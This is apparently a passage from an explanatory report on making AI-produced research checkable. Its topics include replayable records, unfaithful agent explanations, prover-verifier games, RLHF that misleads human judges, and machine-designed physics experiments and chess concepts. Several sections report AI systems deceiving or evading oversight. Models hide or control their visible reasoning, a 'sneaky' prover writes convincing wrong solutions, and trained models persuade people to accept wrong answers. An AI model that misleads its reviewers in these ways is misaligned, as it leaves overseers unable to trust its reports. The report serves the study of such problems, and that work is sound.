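In *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026), Rory Barnes, an astronomer at the University of Washington, suggests a way to preserve a project's history without asking an agent to interpret it. Barnes calls a project "replayable" if later researchers can reconstruct how it came about. The original researchers would publish the agents' instruction files, the full conversation, the name of the model that produced each response, the code's version history, and a "supervision log" that records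 every change a person or an agent made to a file and when they made it.

Barnes places this on a six-level scale. At level 1, the files are consistent and pass their tests. Level 2 requires publishing the files, level 3 adds instructions for reproducing the results exactly, and level 4 adds the complete history. Level 5 requires repeating the work with a different agent, and level 6 requires independent researchers to confirm publicly that they have done the same. Even at level 6, the conclusions may be false.

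To replay a project at level 5, Barnes recommends using the published paper as a plan for a new program and checking that the program's results fall within ranges the original authors set in advance. Entering the old prompts again may not produce the same files, because AI models give varying answers and researchers make some changes by hand.

Recording has to start at the beginning of a project. Barnes had AI agents write vaibify, a tool of about 200,000 lines that helps researchers move their projects up the scale. He no longer has most of the early prompts, so even vaibify's own development can't be fully replayed. Vaibify currently takes projects only to level 3, but it checks every few seconds whether a file has changed and warns the researcher if a later step relied on the old version.

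Dated file changes are valuable because they don't depend on the agent's account of its work. In the hospital project, they would show the minute when D disappeared from the list and that the test at D had already finished. The prompts would be less useful. Barnes hopes that dated prompts and version history together will "help determine agents' motivations", and they may when a researcher gives thousands of instructions, as Barnes did for vaibify. But a five-day autonomous run may have only one prompt, as most of OpenAI's October proofs did. A prompt written before the run can't explain a choice the agent made on day two, so the reader has to rely on what the agent itself wrote.

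### A reason on file may not be the real one

When an agent explains a decision, it generates plausible text that may not match what actually produced the decision. The reasoning it writes while working used to offer a partial check. In late 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are getting better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. OpenAI researchers found that the ability to reason without writing it down improves with pretraining. As models improve, transcripts will therefore probably contain fewer of the real reasons for decisions, and a record built from those transcripts can't recover the missing ones.

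Asking agents to write down their reasons creates a different problem, because they may list ideas only to satisfy the request. Atlas instructs its agent to list two or three postponed alternatives when it chooses a direction, unless only one path was plausible. For the study, Suh and colleagues also told it to generate exactly four hypotheses in each cycle and test two. The average run ended with 22 postponed options and six rejected ones. The tree doesn't distinguish options that may have influenced the agent's choice from any it produced only because it had to list something. Two people who used Atlas for a week looked for the reasons behind particular branches and found only the path the agent had taken.

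A reader can still test a recorded reason against what the agent did. If hospital B also lacks a third of its dates and the agent kept B, missing dates can't be the whole explanation for dropping D. The reader can also check the timing. If the agent dropped D before testing the method there, it can't have been reacting to the result.

The strongest test is to change the circumstances and see whether the decision changes. Researchers could save a copy of the whole project just before the decision and restart the agent from it many times, sometimes with the missing dates filled in and sometimes with a good result at D in place of the bad one. With 20 restarts in each case, the outcome might look like this invented example:

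| | Bad result at D | Good result at D |
|---|---|---|
| Dates missing | Drops D 18 times | Drops D 3 times |
| Dates complete | Drops D 17 times | Drops D once |

In this case, filling in the dates hardly changes the agent's choice, while a good result nearly always leads it to keep the hospital. The recorded reason would be false, or at best a small part of the truth, even if every entry in the folder agreed with it. Each restart needs to run only until the agent makes its choice, so the test could take fairly little compute. But it requires the files, the full contents of the agent's working memory, and the same model, which the company may have withdrawn. Barnes prefers models with downloadable weights because they are more transparent. Researchers can also keep a copy of these models.

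Someone who only needs to know whether the method works doesn't need to know why the agent dropped hospital D. They can learn from the entry for day two that the hospital existed and where its results are, then test the method on the two thirds of its patients whose dates are complete. If the predictions get worse there too, the 4-point average is misleading.

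## Training models to write solutions people can check

A well-kept record is still hard to use if the agent's writing is hard to follow. Training can make that writing worse when it rewards only right answers, because the model isn't rewarded for showing its work clearly. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this at OpenAI with school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, then tried to train a model to write solutions that a weaker model could check.

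OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary for general readers, describes a model from the GPT-4 family that was first trained only to get the right answer. The model solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible, even when the answers were right. The summary reports that people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as they did judging solutions from less heavily trained models.

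### How the game works

Cem Anil and colleagues proposed prover–verifier games in 2021 and tried them on simple yes-or-no problems. Kirchner and colleagues later used the idea to make written solutions easier for people to check. The prover, a strong model, writes solutions. The verifier, a much weaker model with about a thousandth of the prover's training compute, scores each solution by how likely it seems to be right.

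In each round, the researchers first train the verifier to give right solutions higher scores than wrong solutions to the same problems. They can label the solutions because they know all the answers. The prover then writes new solutions, with instructions either to be helpful and solve the problem correctly or to be "sneaky" and write a convincing solution with a wrong answer.

The prover's reward depends on v, the verifier's score for a solution minus its average score for the prover's solutions to the same problem in the same role:

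| Solution | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|
| Right, and more convincing than average | +v | −v |
| Wrong, and more convincing than average | −v | +v |
| No more convincing than average | −1 | −1 |

Suppose four helpful solutions score 5, 4, 3 and 0. The average is 3, so v is 2, 1, 0 and −3. The solution that scored 5 earns two points if it is right and loses two if it is wrong. The solutions that scored 3 and 0 each lose one point even if they are right, so a correct solution earns points only if the verifier scores it above average. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first. It worked less well, probably because helpful and sneaky solutions soon differed so much in style that the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

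OpenAI illustrates how the sneaky solutions changed with a problem in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The correct answer for the father's age is 45. A sneaky solution from round 1 gets Shawna's age right but miscalculates her father's as 5 × 9 = 36. One from round 3 gives Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. Both multiplications are correct, but the problem has been misread.

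Both models start each round from their original versions. Only the verifier's training examples change, to include the tricks from earlier rounds. The prover then has to find new tricks, which takes longer and longer. The game worked for only some sizes of verifier. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and the prover wrote repetitive nonsense. When the two were the same size, the prover became accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that better settings would have fixed this.

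### What people could judge in 45 seconds

Kirchner and colleagues tested whether the training also helped people by having 75 participants judge solutions from different stages of training, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. Over 15,983 judgements, participants became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions as the rounds went on. By the end, they judged these solutions as well as they judged the starting model's, although the trained model solved far more problems. The game used no human judgements, so what the prover learned from a small model had carried over to human readers.

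A smaller pilot study suggested that people also got worse at catching the sneaky solutions. Only ten people took part, and they saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the result. If the result is right, a company that releases the helpful prover also releases a model that training has made better at deceiving people, because the helpful and sneaky provers are the same model with different instructions.

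The experiment used a time limit to simulate work that is too hard for its reader, because anyone with a few minutes could solve these problems without help. It can't show whether the result holds for a reader with two weeks to check a 200-page proof.

### The legibility tax

The model trained to write checkable solutions solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correct answers, a loss known as the legibility tax. OpenAI reports that training for checkability improved accuracy half as much as training for correctness did. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracy of the checkable model as 60% and that of the other as 80%. An auditor may still prefer the less accurate model if its mistakes are easier to spot.

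A similar drop in accuracy appears when models repair broken Lean proofs. In *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* (2026), a model trained only to make repairs fixed 31.2% of the proofs on the first attempt, while one also trained to explain the errors fixed 27.4%. The explanations did help another model, which fixed 29% of the proofs when given them, but only 4% when given explanations that the explaining model wrote before training. Part of that gain may come from explanations that simply state the repair.

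Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had overestimated the legibility tax, because their prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to present it. They suggested letting one model solve the problem in any way and training another to rewrite the solution for a reader.

### Solving first and rewriting afterwards

Kim and Lee built such a system. They trained a solver only for right answers and then left it unchanged. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's work and has to keep its answer. The game is otherwise much the same, with a sneaky translator that argues for wrong answers and a verifier that learns to catch it. A convincing rewrite earns points only if the solver was right. The share of school problems solved was:

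| Model | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover–verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the tax almost disappeared. But the comparison with the ordinary game probably overstates the new method's advantage. The ordinary prover had no room to reason before writing its solution, and Kim and Lee think this may have been another main cause of its low score. They also used small, old models and did not test whether people found the rewrites easier to judge.

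One of their own examples gives some reason for doubt. A library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the question asks for the total. After eight rounds of training, the translator gives 42 books for the first day and 3 × 42 = 126 for the second, then answers 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator gives the same two numbers and answers 126. This is only one example, but in it the training removed the step a reader most needed. Both texts contain the same steps, so the reader has to do the addition to know which answer is right.

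Kim and Lee count a translation as faithful if it has the same answer as the original, even if the reasoning differs. This may be harmless in mathematics, where a different valid argument still shows that the answer is right, but it could be a serious problem in a research run, because people need to know what the agent did. A tidy account of the hospital study could report the same 4-point gain but describe different steps, leaving out the decision to drop hospital D.

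Lean can check every rewrite of a formal proof exactly. In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) trained a model to shorten finished Lean proofs. In one version of the training, the reward was the fraction of the proof's length that the model removed, or zero if Lean rejected the result. With repeated attempts, the model shortened proofs by an average of 87% on one set of problems and 57% on a harder set. It also shortened an AI model's proofs of four 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems by 49%. But a shorter proof is not always easier to read. The readable edition of the Riemann proof was about four times as long as the compact one. The same training could reward any other measure that a program can compute, but it would need one that tracks what people understand.

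### Easy to check but hard to learn from

A solution that people can check may not show them why it works. For example, the sum of the first n odd numbers is n², as in 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. The formula holds for n = 1, and adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, turns n² into (n + 1)², which proves it for every n. Anyone who knows some algebra can check this proof in seconds, but a picture explains more. In the picture, each odd number is an L-shaped border of dots that turns a square into the next larger square. Someone who has seen it can adapt it to the even numbers, whose borders build rectangles of 1 × 2, 2 × 3 and 3 × 4 dots.

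Kirchner and colleagues similarly separate checking whether a solution is right from explaining how the model reached it, and argue that correctness matters more when the stakes are high. That priority suits the auditor of the billing program better than the engineer who has to change it.

A method from the company Sakana AI comes closer to teaching. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, give a "teacher" model both a problem and its solution and train it only to explain how to get from one to the other. Its reward is

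S − λK.

S rises with the probability that a student model assigns to the correct solution after reading the explanation. K measures how far the student's predictions for each word of the explanation differ from those of the teacher, which has already seen the solution. The number λ sets the weight given to K. K penalizes steps that make sense only to someone who already knows the answer. Without it, the teacher could score well just by repeating the solution.

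Cetin and colleagues then trained student models on explanations of about 17,000 problems and gave them new problems in mathematics and science. Small students averaged 49.5%, compared with 46.6% for those trained on edited reasoning from much larger models. For larger students, the scores were 73.2% and 71.5%. The gains were modest, and on one of the three tests, a 30-question competition, the advantage was a single question in both comparisons. Still, solving new problems is better evidence of learning than judging a finished solution. But these models trained on thousands of explanations, while a person may have only one to read.

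Short explanations are not necessarily the most useful. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected 84,396 pieces of visible reasoning from 12 models, gave weaker models the opening part of each, and recorded whether they could finish the problem. The most accurate model's reasoning ranked 11th out of 12 for usefulness, while the model with the longest reasoning ranked second. More accurate models tended to produce less useful reasoning (a correlation of −0.39), with clear exceptions such as Kimi K2 Thinking, which tied for third in accuracy and ranked first for usefulness.

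A lab study in *Explorable Proofs* (2026) also provides some evidence from people. It tested a tool that links a written proof to a Lean version, so that readers can see a step worked out on a concrete example or trace what it depends on. An instructor preferred the descriptions of proofs written by participants who used the tool to those written by participants who used a chatbot. Explaining a proof is the weakest of the three signs of understanding, but it requires more than judging the proof right or wrong. A model could in principle be rewarded for how well people explain or adapt its proofs, but Kirchner, Kim and Cetin all used other models as readers during training.

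### Rewarding whatever people approve of

Rewarding the model for solutions that people find clear might be simpler, but it could teach the model to sound right even when it is wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people are likely to prefer. The training made the model more convincing but no better at its tasks. People who had three to ten minutes to judge each answer accepted wrong answers more often after the training, by 24.1% on questions about a long story and 18.3% on programming problems.

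In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the code and found that the training software had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable, and that the reward model was never given the stories. Training therefore rewarded answers mainly for sounding right rather than for being right. When they supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and there was no sign that the model was exploiting its rewards.

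Their reply weakens the original evidence, but the worry remains. They repeated only one of the experiments and did not run the tests with people. When they used the shortened stories again with the newer model, the model learned little and did not exploit the rewards, so the missing text can't be the whole explanation. They also accept that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead.

In a similar experiment, Kirchner and colleagues rewarded their prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its answer was right. In each round, they trained it until fewer than a fifth of its answers were correct. The verifier gradually became harder to fool, but people's judgements did not improve significantly in the pilot study. In the full game, the prover's answers are checked against known answers, so it earns no points in the helpful role for a convincing mistake.

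### Research has no answer key

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2026) considers agents that research whether other AI models are safe. Some parts of that work have clear answers, such as whether the code runs. Other parts have no known answers and require judgements that even experts often get wrong, such as what an experiment implies about a model's behaviour elsewhere. If agents are rewarded for human approval of those judgements, training removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Further training could then make the agents' papers more convincing without making them more reliable.

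An AI verifier would not solve this by itself. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), AI judges approved about 74% of research proposals that reviewers for a leading machine-learning conference had scored low for soundness. One judge flagged a proposal's lack of efficiency measurements and still rated it highly. The reviewers' scores are opinions too, but a verifier this lenient would reward a lot of weak research.

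Questioning the author may work better than reading a finished text. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, for up to 12 rounds about graduate-level science problems. Sonnet was instructed to defend a wrong answer. Haiku accepted that answer in 6.1% of 198 runs, and in 9.1% when Sonnet was also told that its questioner was a smaller model. But Sonnet was not trained to fool Haiku, and every question had a known answer.

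Bowkis and colleagues see two main approaches. Developers could train agents on problems with known answers and hope that good habits carry over to research, but they would need a way to check whether they had. They could also break a hard judgement into smaller ones that people can check. Some of these would still need expert judgement, and combining them is difficult, partly because they can share the same errors. If ten studies each have an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion, but if all ten rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, they could all fail together 10% of the time.

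They also propose training an agent to condense a large body of research into a few new papers that people have time to read. The agent would be scored on how well another agent, given only the new papers, could predict the conclusions of the originals. This would reward informative writing without relying on human approval, but it would also reward accurate summaries of false conclusions. For example, a perfect summary of the alarm project would lead its reader to predict that no signal inside the model could work, which the agent's experiments had not established. To detect this problem, researchers would need projects whose correct conclusions they already knew. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using finished research that is too recent to be in the models' training data.

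## Physics experiments and chess moves found by machines

Some machine-made work comes without an explanation. A computer search for a better instrument produces a list of parts and settings, and a chess program produces a move. People can test these without trusting the machine, by simulating the instrument or playing on from the position, but these tests don't show why the design or move works. Physicists have tried to find out by taking designs apart and by having a machine write a general rule instead of a single layout. Chess researchers have tried to teach experts from examples, without explaining the moves in words.

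### A search through possible detectors

Gravitational waves are tiny distortions of space that come from events such as black hole collisions. LIGO, the American observatory that first detected them, splits a laser beam between two perpendicular 4-kilometre arms. A passing wave stretches one arm and shrinks the other, which changes the light when the two beams meet again. Humans designed all such detectors so far.

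Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, had a computer search for entirely different detector layouts. Ten mirrors and beam splitters (partly reflecting mirrors that divide a beam) can form more than 100 million layouts, each with its own distances, reflectivities and other settings, so nobody could try them one by one. The team instead simulated a grid of cells, each with a beam splitter in the middle and a mirror on every side. A mirror that lets all the light through has no effect, so the computer could add or remove a part by gradually changing a number. A 3×3 grid has up to 187 such numbers. One choice of settings reproduces Voyager, a planned successor to today's LIGO.

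The search program, Urania, started from a pool of thousands of designs and worked on 1,000 at a time, adjusting the settings in whichever direction improved the simulated sensitivity. It usually picked good designs to work on but sometimes took a poor one, to avoid getting stuck. Another process kept removing parts that made no difference. The search used about 1.5 million hours of processor time. Progress came in jumps, when the search found a new strategy, with long periods of little or no improvement in between.

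Krenn and colleagues had to set the search's goal carefully. They measured sensitivity at 100 frequencies because, with fewer, the search produced designs that responded strongly in very narrow bands around the tested frequencies. Such a detector meets its specification without doing what was intended, like the sorting program that returns an empty list. They also penalised designs with enough laser power to distort the optics or overload the light sensors.

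### What the designs promise

More than 50 designs beat Voyager, even after the researchers had tuned over 50 of Voyager's own settings for the same frequencies. The advantage must therefore come largely from the layout. These are the gains of the best design for each target, at the frequency where it did best:

| Target | Frequencies | Sensitivity compared with tuned Voyager |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose detector | 20–5,000 Hz | 4.2 times |
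| Black holes left by the earliest stars | 10–30 Hz | 2.2 times |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 Hz | 4.0 times |
| Aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 800–3,000 Hz | 5.3 times |

A detector that is twice as sensitive can pick up the same event from twice as far away, so it covers eight times the volume of space. The neutron-star design is 4.1 times as sensitive on average, which could mean 69 times as many detections. The supernova design is only 1.6 times as sensitive on average, which could mean about four times as many.

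Nobody has built any of these detectors, according to *Generative Optical Design*, the project page of Adhikari's group, Caltech Experimental Gravity. The page suggests testing the key physics in a small prototype first. The gains in the table leave out thermal noise, the tiny random motion of the mirrors' coatings. Krenn and colleagues calculated this noise for simplified versions of three designs and found it unacceptably high in the ones that bounced light between mirrors very close together. A longer path allows a wider beam, which reduces the noise, so they raised the minimum distance from 10 centimetres to 5 metres and optimised the designs again. The general-purpose design still needs better coatings to deliver its full gain at low frequencies.

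### Taking three designs apart

To find out how the designs worked, the physicists simplified them. They tried making each mirror fully transparent or as reflective as allowed, and kept the change if it hardly affected sensitivity. They replaced branches that carried almost no signal with plain lasers, and replaced groups of mirrors that only delayed the light with a single mirror. Then they optimised what was left and worked out what each remaining part did.

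Most of the designs the physicists examined share an unusual arrangement. LIGO sends one laser through a beam splitter at the corner of the L and into both arms. In the new designs, two lasers feed the arms separately, and the beam splitter combines the light on its way out. If the lasers are exactly out of step, the laser light has opposite signs at the corner's two outputs, but the gravitational-wave signal has the same sign at both. A mirror across one output sends its light back, so the laser light cancels and the signals add up at the other output. The general-purpose design does this with two 36-watt lasers, while Voyager needs one 152-watt laser. Keeping two lasers synchronized may be too hard with current technology, but the physicists understood the arrangement well enough to suggest splitting a single laser near the corner instead.

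The supernova design contains mirrors weighing only 10 grams, which the light can push. To check whether this mattered, the researchers made every mirror infinitely heavy in the simulation. The signal was about 1,000 times stronger with the original masses than with infinite ones, while the quantum noise was only slightly higher. This is good evidence for the explanation because the effect disappeared when the researchers removed its supposed cause. Physicists already knew the mechanism, called an optical spring, from work on LIGO's layout, and the new design generalises it.

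The general-purpose design has two published explanations. According to the paper, the design uses a known way of cancelling noise from the light's pressure on the mirrors, and a little light leaking back into the detector improves sensitivity at 30 Hz by a factor of 1.4. On the project page, the explanation is instead an arrangement that widens the range of frequencies the detector responds to. The paper's explanation has better support, because the paper includes a calculation of what happens without the leak and reports that most of the design's gain is at low frequencies.

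Krenn and colleagues call the neutron-star design the most unintuitive of the three. They could explain what several parts do, but simplifying the layout enough to present it halved its sensitivity. That would reduce the number of detections by a factor of about eight, from 69 times the tuned Voyager's to roughly nine times. Explaining the simplified version may therefore not explain why the original was so good.

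### Half a year without the big picture

According to the 2023 abstract, the researchers could "conceptualize" the unorthodox designs. Mario Krenn is less hopeful in a later essay in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion, 2026). After half a year of analysis, the team still could not grasp the overall idea. They could calculate what the designs would do, but "failed to understand why they worked".

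The two statements can be reconciled. The team had explained parts of three designs and recognised some familiar effects in them, but it had not found a principle that would have led a physicist to these layouts or that could be used to choose a layout for a different target. The remaining designs are in a public collection for others to study.

Krenn's group had earlier had more success with smaller experiments. In 2017 it learned a new way to entangle photons, particles of light, from a computer-generated design, though such designs usually took weeks to understand. It then built Theseus, a program that draws each experiment as a simple graph and removes the unnecessary parts. Krenn and Champion say people can usually understand these solutions immediately. In one case the researchers saw why a design for particles with two possible states worked, and extended it to particles with more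 than two. The graphs helped because they left so little to explain, but it may not be possible to draw a gravitational-wave detector that simply.

Some follow-up work makes the search faster. Krenn and a co-author (June 2025) presented a simulator that calculates directly how each setting affects the result, so the search no longer has to rerun the simulation for every small change. Researchers will be able to find more designs this way, which they will then have to explain.

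### A program that draws the layouts

Another way to get an explanation is to ask for a general method instead of a single design. In *Meta-Designing Quantum Experiments with Language Models*, Arlt, Duan and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write a short Python program that produces a family of experiments, one for each size. They call this meta-design, and compare it to a program that makes a regular polygon by drawing a line and turning by 360/N degrees, repeated N times. Unlike a drawing of one heptagon, the program shows what all regular polygons have in common.

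One of their families is the Greenberger–Horne–Zeilinger (GHZ) states. Each photon can be in mode 0 or mode 1, for example horizontal or vertical polarisation. In a GHZ state, measuring the photons gives either all 0s or all 1s, and the result isn't settled in advance. Each source in the experiments creates a pair of photons and sends them to two different detectors. A run counts only if every detector receives exactly one photon.

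Four detectors are arranged in a ring, with a source of photon pairs between each two neighbours. The sources between detectors 1 and 2 and between 3 and 4 emit photons in state 0. The sources between 2 and 3 and between 4 and 1 emit photons in state 1. Four photons can reach four different detectors only if the first two sources fire, giving 0000, or the other two do, giving 1111. Nothing in the experiment records which two fired, so the photons end up in a combination of 0000 and 1111, which is the GHZ state.

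Extending this layout to six photons takes a bigger ring, but a reader who has only the layout has to guess that. An obvious wrong guess is to add two detectors with their own pair of sources, one making 0s and the other 1s. The new photons then don't have to agree with the first four, so the result includes 000011 and 111100. A program for the whole family needs only one loop, which places a source between each detector and the next, alternates between 0 and 1, and joins the last detector to the first.

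The loop also shows why the method works at every even size. If one source in the ring fires, its neighbours can't, because a shared detector would get two photons. The next detector must then get its photon from the source after that, and so on around the ring, so there are always exactly two possibilities. Someone who has followed this can predict, without a simulation, that removing one of the sources that make 1s will leave only the all-0 outcome, even in a ring of 100 detectors.

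### Three examples and many continuations

Calculating which state a layout produces is much easier than finding a layout that produces a given state. To train the model on the harder task, Arlt and colleagues generated 56 million random programs, ran each at three sizes, and had the model predict the program from the three resulting states.

The researchers then gave the model the first three states of 20 families that physicists care about, and collected between 800 and 2,500 attempts at each family. For six families, the best program also produced the correct states beyond the first three. Physicists already knew rules for four of these families. The rules for the other two were new, and one of them describes states in which no two neighbouring particles are both "up", a pattern known from experiments with atoms. Gragera Garcés (2026) reports in *Meta-design* that the model also found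 a second, completely different rule for a family that already had one.

For another six families, the program matched the first three states but failed on later ones. Any three examples fit many rules. The numbers 1, 2, 4 could continue with 8, if each number doubles, or with 7, if the gaps grow by one. For the Dyck 1 family, the layouts from the fourth onwards lacked some of the required terms, and even the first three, which were correct, contained sources that contributed nothing. The model failed to match the first three states of the remaining eight families, some of which may have no rule that works with the available parts.

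The researchers checked only the first five members of each family by simulation. Every program that got the fourth right also got the fifth right, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that the programs work for all sizes. For the ring, a person can prove this by reading the loop, whereas a single layout would contain nothing comparable to read.

Nobody had built the new experiments in a laboratory when Gragera Garcés wrote in April 2026. According to the University of Tübingen's *AI develops easily understandable solutions for unusual experiments in quantum physics*, the approach produces rules that researchers can "examine, understand, and apply to new problems", but the evidence is mostly that Arlt and colleagues could themselves see repeated building blocks in the layouts. They didn't test whether other physicists could explain or adapt the programs. The approach also needs a family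 of experiments with a regular pattern. Arlt and colleagues suggest using it for gravitational-wave detectors, but it isn't obvious what sizes 1, 2 and 3 of such a detector would be.

### Chess ideas without names

A chess move is easier to test than a detector but can be just as hard to explain. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find chess ideas in AlphaZero that people didn't have and teach them to grandmasters.

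AlphaZero's neural network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues treated a concept as a set of weights on those numbers that score how strongly the concept is present in a position. To find the weights, they compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with a worse line it had considered, and required the positions in the better line to score higher. For example, if a position in the better line has the numbers (3, 1) and one in the worse line has (1, 2), the weights (1, 0) give scores of 3 and 1. The method looks for small weights, most of them zero, so that a concept depends on as little of the network as possible.

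This produces many candidate concepts, and most are useless to anyone else. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), the published version of the study, describes how the researchers filtered them by testing whether each concept could be taught. They picked positions that scored high on the concept, trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on the stronger version's choices in some of them, and checked whether it then chose better moves in the others. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

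A second filter tested for novelty, keeping a concept if patterns from AlphaZero's own games described it better than patterns from human games did. The remaining concepts had no names. The researchers had a set of weights for each concept and positions that illustrated it, and they could teach the concept only by showing those positions.

Other work also suggests that the best chess programs may be able to explain little of their play in words. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers, which contribute more to how well it plays.

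### Four grandmasters, before and after

Four top grandmasters took part in the test. They first solved puzzles based on the concepts, then studied more puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Their score was how often they chose AlphaZero's move.

All four grandmasters found more of AlphaZero's moves in the last phase than in the first. Each phase had 12 or 16 puzzles, and the grandmasters improved by about five, three, two and one. Schut and colleagues describe one concept that carried over to the new puzzles and one that didn't.

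A gain of one puzzle means little by itself, since a player might do that much better or worse on another day. All four players improved, which is more informative. If the lesson had no effect and each player was equally likely to do better or worse, all four would improve one time in 16, so luck is an unlikely but possible explanation.

The study had no control group, so it can't show that the concepts caused the improvement. By the last phase the grandmasters had seen many similar unusual puzzles. They may have learned that AlphaZero's answer tends to be a move they would normally dismiss, and started looking for such moves. A second group could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions before taking the same final test. If that group improved as much, the gain would have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style. Four people are also too few to estimate how much a typical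 grandmaster would gain, and the study didn't test whether the players used the ideas in their own games.

In the study, players who had spent their lives on chess appear to have learned something new from a handful of examples, which makes it hard to argue that AlphaZero's ideas are beyond human understanding. Weaker players might need far more examples, or an explanation that nobody has yet written.

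### Passing an idea on

These kinds of knowledge differ most when someone has to use them in a new situation. Suppose an engineer building the supernova detector can't get mirrors that weigh as little as 10 grams. From the partial explanation, the engineer knows that the light has to push the mirrors and that heavier ones will weaken the effect, but not whether a different layout would now be better. To find that out, the engineer would have to run the search again with a higher minimum mirror weight.

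A physicist who has read the ring program can build a size nobody has simulated, and can teach the rule to a student in a few minutes. A grandmaster who has learned one of AlphaZero's concepts may be able to use it at once, but can't easily tell a colleague what it is or when it stops applying, so the colleague would have to study the examples too. By the standard of explaining, predicting and modifying, the grandmaster can predict some things but explain little. That is enough to win a game, but an engineer who has to justify an expensive detector would need more.

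Krenn and Champion propose building an AI teacher that would explain a machine's discovery, answer questions, draw diagrams and set exercises to test the student. They had seen no practical effort to build one. Schut and colleagues' three phases, with a control group added, would be a sensible way to test it. Physicists could predict what happens to a detector when someone removes a mirror or changes the mirror's weight, take the lessons, and then make the same kind of prediction for a design they hadn't seen. Researchers could check both sets of predictions with the existing simulator.

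## Rules that require an explanation

Krenn's team spent half a year studying the detector designs because its members wanted to know how they worked. Most machine-made work won't find such patient readers, so some institutions now make the person who submits it do the explaining. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires a video in which an author explains the paper. LLVM, the compiler framework that Lattner created, expects contributors to understand any code they submit, even if an AI wrote it. The EU AI Act requires companies to document the reasons for the design of certain AI systems. These rules, and two related ones, differ in who hears the explanation and in whether anyone tests it:

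| Rule | What needs explaining | Who explains | To whom | How anyone checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STOC 2027 | Results, proof ideas and main difficulties | An author, on video | Reviewers | Reviewers may watch the video |
| Hiring proposal | Up to three recent papers | The job candidate | The hiring committee | Live questions, for example at a blackboard |
| LLVM | The change to the code | The contributor | Reviewers, in public | Questions during review |
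| Linux kernel | Which AI tools helped | The contributor | Anyone who reads the change history | Mostly trust |
| EU AI Act | Design, data and tests of a high-risk system | The company that sells it | Authorities | Self-assessment or an outside body, then possible inspection |

### Twice as many papers

According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. The organisers feared that the 99-member programme committee would have too many papers to discuss properly, that more of the papers would be mediocre, and that some speakers wouldn't be able to answer basic questions about their own results. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. The organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and perhaps many more without new rules.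 Submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, had just risen from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year.

STOC therefore limits each author to five submissions, which are public and carry the authors' names. The organisers want authors to stand behind their work and to submit finished papers instead of rushed drafts. Public papers also let reviewers use AI without breaking confidentiality. Everyone may use AI but should disclose how.

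In November STOC's public list showed 1,665 papers, slightly more than the top of the expected range. The limit may still have helped, since nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it. But it can't do much about a thousand new authors who submit one paper each. The list predates the video deadline, so the number under review may have fallen since.

The rules would have stopped OpenAI from submitting its October release as published, because STOC accepts only human authors and every paper in the release lists "OpenAI" as author. To submit all 700-plus papers, OpenAI would have needed over 140 people willing to be named as authors on five each, and someone able to explain each paper on camera.

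### Twenty minutes on camera

STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for a talk of about 20 to 30 minutes that covers the problem, the main results, the ideas behind the proofs, and how the authors overcame the main difficulties. The speaker must be an author and must be visible. AI may help with the slides and editing but may not give the talk. STOC treats a paper without a video as withdrawn.

This is close to what someone needs to adapt a proof later. If an author can explain which step was difficult and how they got past it, the reader learns where a change is likely to cause trouble. Alpöge would have struggled to record such a talk on the day he released the Riemann proof.

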